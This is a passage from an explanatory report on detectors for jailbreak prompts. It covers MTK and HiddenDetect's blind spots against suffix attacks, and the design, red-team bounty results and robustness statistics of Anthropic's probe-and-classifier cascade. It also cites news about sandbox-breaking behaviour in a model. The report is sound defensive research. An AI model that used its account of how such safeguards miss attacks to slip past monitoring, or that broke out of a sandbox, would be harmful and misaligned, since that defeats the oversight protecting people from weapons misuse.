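| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 suffix-attack replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new references raised detection of the suffix attack from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other families from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control changed almost nothing, so the form of the new prompts caused these changes. The average across all twelve families, weighted equally, rose from 72% to 75%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which attacks the operator expects. On Mistral, the new references lowered detection of the suffix attack and nearly every other family.

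The 100% is also no longer a result for an unseen attack, because the bank contained examples of the attack's form. It shows that an operator can adapt MTK quickly once an attack is known, as GuardrailAgent does by adding prompts to its store. But a new entry in GuardrailAgent's store mainly affects prompts that resemble it, whereas new references in MTK's bank can change the rank of every prompt, so the operator would have to retest all the other attack families after each update.

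### Tracing MTK's scores

MTK's ranks are simple enough to check by hand. Tehabsim and colleagues recomputed them from the formula and matched the released values almost exactly, then looked at which reference prompts produced the ranks.

Suffix attacks did the opposite of what MTK's developers expected. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, these attacks had fewer harmful references ahead of their closest harmless ones than ordinary harmless prompts do, so they looked more harmless than normal by MTK's distance measure. The isolation forest still gave them fairly high scores because it responds to any departure from the usual pattern, including unusually low ranks. The low ranks may also explain why so many of these attacks had almost the same score on Llama-2. Ranks can't fall below 5.5, so prompts near that minimum at most layers would have very similar rank sequences. On Mistral, where MTK's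 released seed caught all of these attacks, their ranks were higher than normal.

A flag from MTK therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt resembles known harmful ones, because the final score doesn't show the direction of the difference, which is visible in the ranks.

The same tracing led to the three badly formatted reference prompts mentioned at the start, which were in the harmful part of the Llama-2 bank and often ranked close to suffix attacks. Across the 50 banks, AUROC for the suffix attack rose with the number of these entries (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered AUROC, while replacing ordinary entries had a much smaller effect. Part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise the attack therefore came from formatting errors, much like the dataset shortcuts that Fomin found in probes. The entries mainly affected how MTK ranked the attacks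 and do not explain why it missed them at the 5% limit. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this only on Llama-2.

HiddenDetect's scores are also easy to inspect, since an engineer can see which refusal words contributed at which layer. The word list is worth checking because, alongside "sorry" and "illegal", it includes "Subject", which is common in harmless emails.

### Newer models and adaptive attackers

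None of the four models is current, and larger models may represent harmful intent more clearly or in different layers. The traffic only approximates a real service's, and an automated system labelled the WildChat messages as harmless. Some of the attacks may have been ineffective. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave help someone could act on. A prompt that a detector missed in this study is therefore often not a successful jailbreak.

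The attacks were all published prompts, and none were adaptive. When Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, MTK caught 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while HiddenDetect, GradSafe and two other detectors caught between 0% and 28%. But MTK's developers designed the attacks on it themselves, and they acknowledge that stronger ones may follow. They also set the threshold on Dolly prompts, and MTK would probably have caught fewer of these attacks if they had set it on real users' messages.

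## A probe and a classifier combined: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tests its detectors by paying people to attack them and keep revising their attacks, which hardly any of the studies above did. The detectors described here protect commercial Claude models and look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The first version

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The name refers to a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not help with. For instance, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

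A language model without refusal training wrote prompts and answers to illustrate the rules. The team then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the form of known jailbreaks, and had a model write new attacks. They added a lot of harmless text and fine-tuned two classifiers on the mixture. One classifier checked the prompt, while the other scored the answer and updated that score at every token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the team could change the rules and generate new examples.

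Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, meaning to try to break it on the company's behalf, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to show a success, but a software error had let text through after the classifier flagged it.

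The prototype refused too many ordinary requests, so the team trained a more practical version. With this version, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% when unprotected. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming tested the prototype, which was stricter than this version. Anthropic later reported that its bug bounty for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

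Judging prompts and answers separately also left a weakness, because some exchanges look harmful only when a detector reads both halves together.

### From one large classifier to a cascade

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned version of the small commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the protected model generates them, with the prompt as context. The software stores its work on earlier tokens, so each batch adds little computation and checking the answer avoids the usual delay.

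A classifier trained to judge prompts also worked on exchanges, so the exchange classifier needed no special training. But it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, whose answer classifier was a smaller model.

To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade of two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

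1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and better software had already cut the cost by a factor of 3, so the cascade itself contributed only a factor of about 1.8.

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, that was the stage to replace, and a probe costs almost nothing to run. The final system works as follows:

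1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes an exchange, a linear probe scores each token, and a running average smooths the scores.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a threshold, the answer continues without a further check.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

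The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Since that stage now uses nearly all the compute, the system should need about 7.9 times less compute than the text-only cascade (0.43/0.055). Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of roughly 8.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where both scores are logits, the numbers that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the second model's verdict replaces the probe's.

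In Anthropic's system, the probe's mistakes still matter after an exchange reaches the classifier, because the final calculation includes the probe's score. That score is modest for an attack that the probe rated barely high enough to send to the classifier.

### Training a probe to wait for the harm

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose a long answer is harmless until its last paragraph. The whole exchange is labelled "harmful", so ordinary training would penalise the probe for every low score in the harmless part, and the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless openings.

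Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss. If z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at token t and ℓₜ is the usual loss there, the total is

L = Σₜ wₜ ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Constitutional Classifiers++ sets it to 1. In an invented exchange with four positions and smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight.

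| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with score-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the harm at the end | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe gives a high score at the end, so the weighted loss barely penalizes the low scores before it. In the harmless exchange, one mistaken high score accounts for most of the loss. This weighting suits a system in which a single high score can interrupt an answer.

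The weighting and the smoothing each reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the team used every layer of the model, and the rate rose as they used fewer.

These tests used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming of Anthropic's systems. The testers who wrote them had not contributed to the training data, though those who had may have used the same techniques. With each threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than the smaller one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, much as the probes studied by He and colleagues reacted to technical terms.

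### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If each score has random error with variance σ², and the errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² (1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 1 the average is no better than either detector, and with ρ = 0 the variance halves. A modest change in variance can greatly reduce misses when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose harmless messages have an average score of 0 and attacks an average of 5, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the miss rates are:

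| Detector | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2.8% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.5 | 0.4% |

Two text classifiers from the same company, trained on the same examples, are likely to be fooled by the same wording. The probe was trained on similar examples but takes the protected model's activations as input. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than between the scores of the two text classifiers.

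The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a small gain. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation, because adding random noise to a detector also lowers its correlation with others. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used for testing, which somewhat inflates the results for every pair. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the tuning can't explain much of their gain.

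Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. That may be true of this probe, but the suffix attacks in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests showed that it isn't true in general.

### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with the two intermediate systems and with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. They report costs relative to the rebuilt design. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high on a grading checklist as an unprotected model's answer.

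| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best-supported result. It follows from how much traffic reaches the second stage, and it is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. If the original detectors added 23.7%, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

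The refusal results are more mixed. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original figure of 0.38%. The drop from the rebuilt version is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The measurements also differ. The final system's rate comes from a month in which it ran on real traffic without acting on its flags, while the published comparison describes refusal rates from the first week after deployment.

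A rate of 0.05% is still low, at 500 refusals per million messages, compared with about 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%. A low rate is easier to achieve on a subject as narrow as weapons, because most conversations have nothing to do with it.

Calibration also worked better than in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. Anthropic's team set thresholds for the first two systems to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and both had lower refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic. Calibrating on real users' conversations probably helped.

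### How strong is the robustness claim?

The rates in the table suggest that the final system is nearly four times as robust as the 2025 design, but chance could account for much of the difference because the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities.

A 95% interval shows how much. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant average rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. For the final system, with one vulnerability, the upper limit is the expected number λ at which finding one or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

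e^(−λ) (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.028 per thousand. The same method gives the other limits:

| System | Protected model | Vulnerabilities / queries | Approximate 95% interval, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Text-only cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
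| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap, and the final system's interval covers most of the 2025 design's. Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is fairer. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they found one. Allowing for chance in both counts, two equally robust systems would give a result at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time.

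The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is somewhat better. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do this, against 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers. If the two designs were equally robust, a gap this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. That 4% is probably too low, because queries aren't independent. One skilled tester may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, and may then find several related attacks.

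The protected models also differed between campaigns, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the two cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading checklists, and removed the limit on free queries. They also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 for attacks that answered every question, and paid less for those that answered fewer.

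Some of these changes made the later tests harder for the detector to pass, since better guidance and larger prizes should help testers succeed. But lower rewards for partial successes may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that got answers to six or seven questions, which also count as serious vulnerabilities. And if free access led testers to send more queries per attack, the rate per thousand queries would fall without any improvement in the detector.

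Discovery time doesn't establish that the final system is harder to break either. Its one vulnerability reportedly took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But a minimum over one attack tends to be longer than a minimum over thirteen, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average discovery time for the text-only cascade was 33 hours.

Whether Anthropic is right that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in the final system depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the target questions, and the one serious vulnerability did. They make a narrower claim, that no attack answered all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model.

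For the text-only cascade, testers in the bounty programme found no attack that got answers to all eight either. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the absence of one in a bounty programme does not rule out success by a better-equipped attacker.

Despite these problems, human red-teaming is a much harder test than a fixed collection of prompts. The testers could see when an attempt failed, change it and try again, and they had money at stake. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. A detector that scored 99% on a public dataset might still have failed against these testers. The results are good evidence that serious attacks on this system take a lot of work to find, but only weak evidence of how it compares with its predecessors.

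### What an operator can learn from a flag

The rules behind the training data are easy to read, so a person who disagrees with where the system draws the line between chemistry homework and weapons help can point to a rule and propose a different one. Sharma and colleagues say the categories make the classifiers' intended behaviour interpretable, but the categories don't show whether the trained classifiers behave as intended.

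The rules affect the probe and the classifier only through the training examples, and neither looks up a rule when it scores an exchange. In the published experiments, the effect on the probe was even less direct, because it learned from the scores of another classifier that the team had trained on the examples. Any topic or phrase that was common in the harmful examples could affect the score, even if no rule mentions it.

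When the system refuses, an operator can see both scores and the point in the answer where the total crossed the threshold. An engineer could also work out how much each layer contributed to the probe's score, since a linear probe adds up the layers' contributions. None of this identifies the rule that the exchange supposedly broke, whereas Llama Guard at least gives a category.

Testing the system on pairs of requests written for each rule, like those in Schwarz's study, would show whether it applies the rules or only responds to the topic. This is especially worth testing for the probe, given the extra flags on harmless science.

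After Anthropic made the Fable 5 model available again in mid-2026, it released a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers are and are not designed to block. With this list, a security professional who gets a refusal can check whether the request was supposed to be allowed, and an operator can count mistaken refusals.

### Anthropic's filters since January 2026

The newer filters cover biology and also cybersecurity, where ordinary work resembles misuse more often. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it tuned them conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per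 query would trigger a filter in about 1% of 20-query sessions.

A false alarm now does less damage because Fable passes a blocked request to an older model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse.

SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5's classifiers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July Anthropic had nevertheless added a classifier for a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls, and that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A bounty covers only the attacks its participants try, and the 99% figure applies to an attack Anthropic already knew about.

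Much of the later work has aimed to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

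Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the earlier ones. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have become more accurate, that Anthropic now permits more topics, or that it has raised the thresholds. Telling these explanations apart would require detection rates on the same attacks before and after the change.

Anthropic's decisions about which models to release also depend on these filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's safeguards made it possible to offer the model to everyone. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted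 in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

A miss rate that is acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one, because a successful jailbreak of the more capable model gives the attacker more help. Amodei's statement therefore doesn't imply that the classifiers had become worse. The release pause is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes that delay as a precaution and not a response to a particular security risk.
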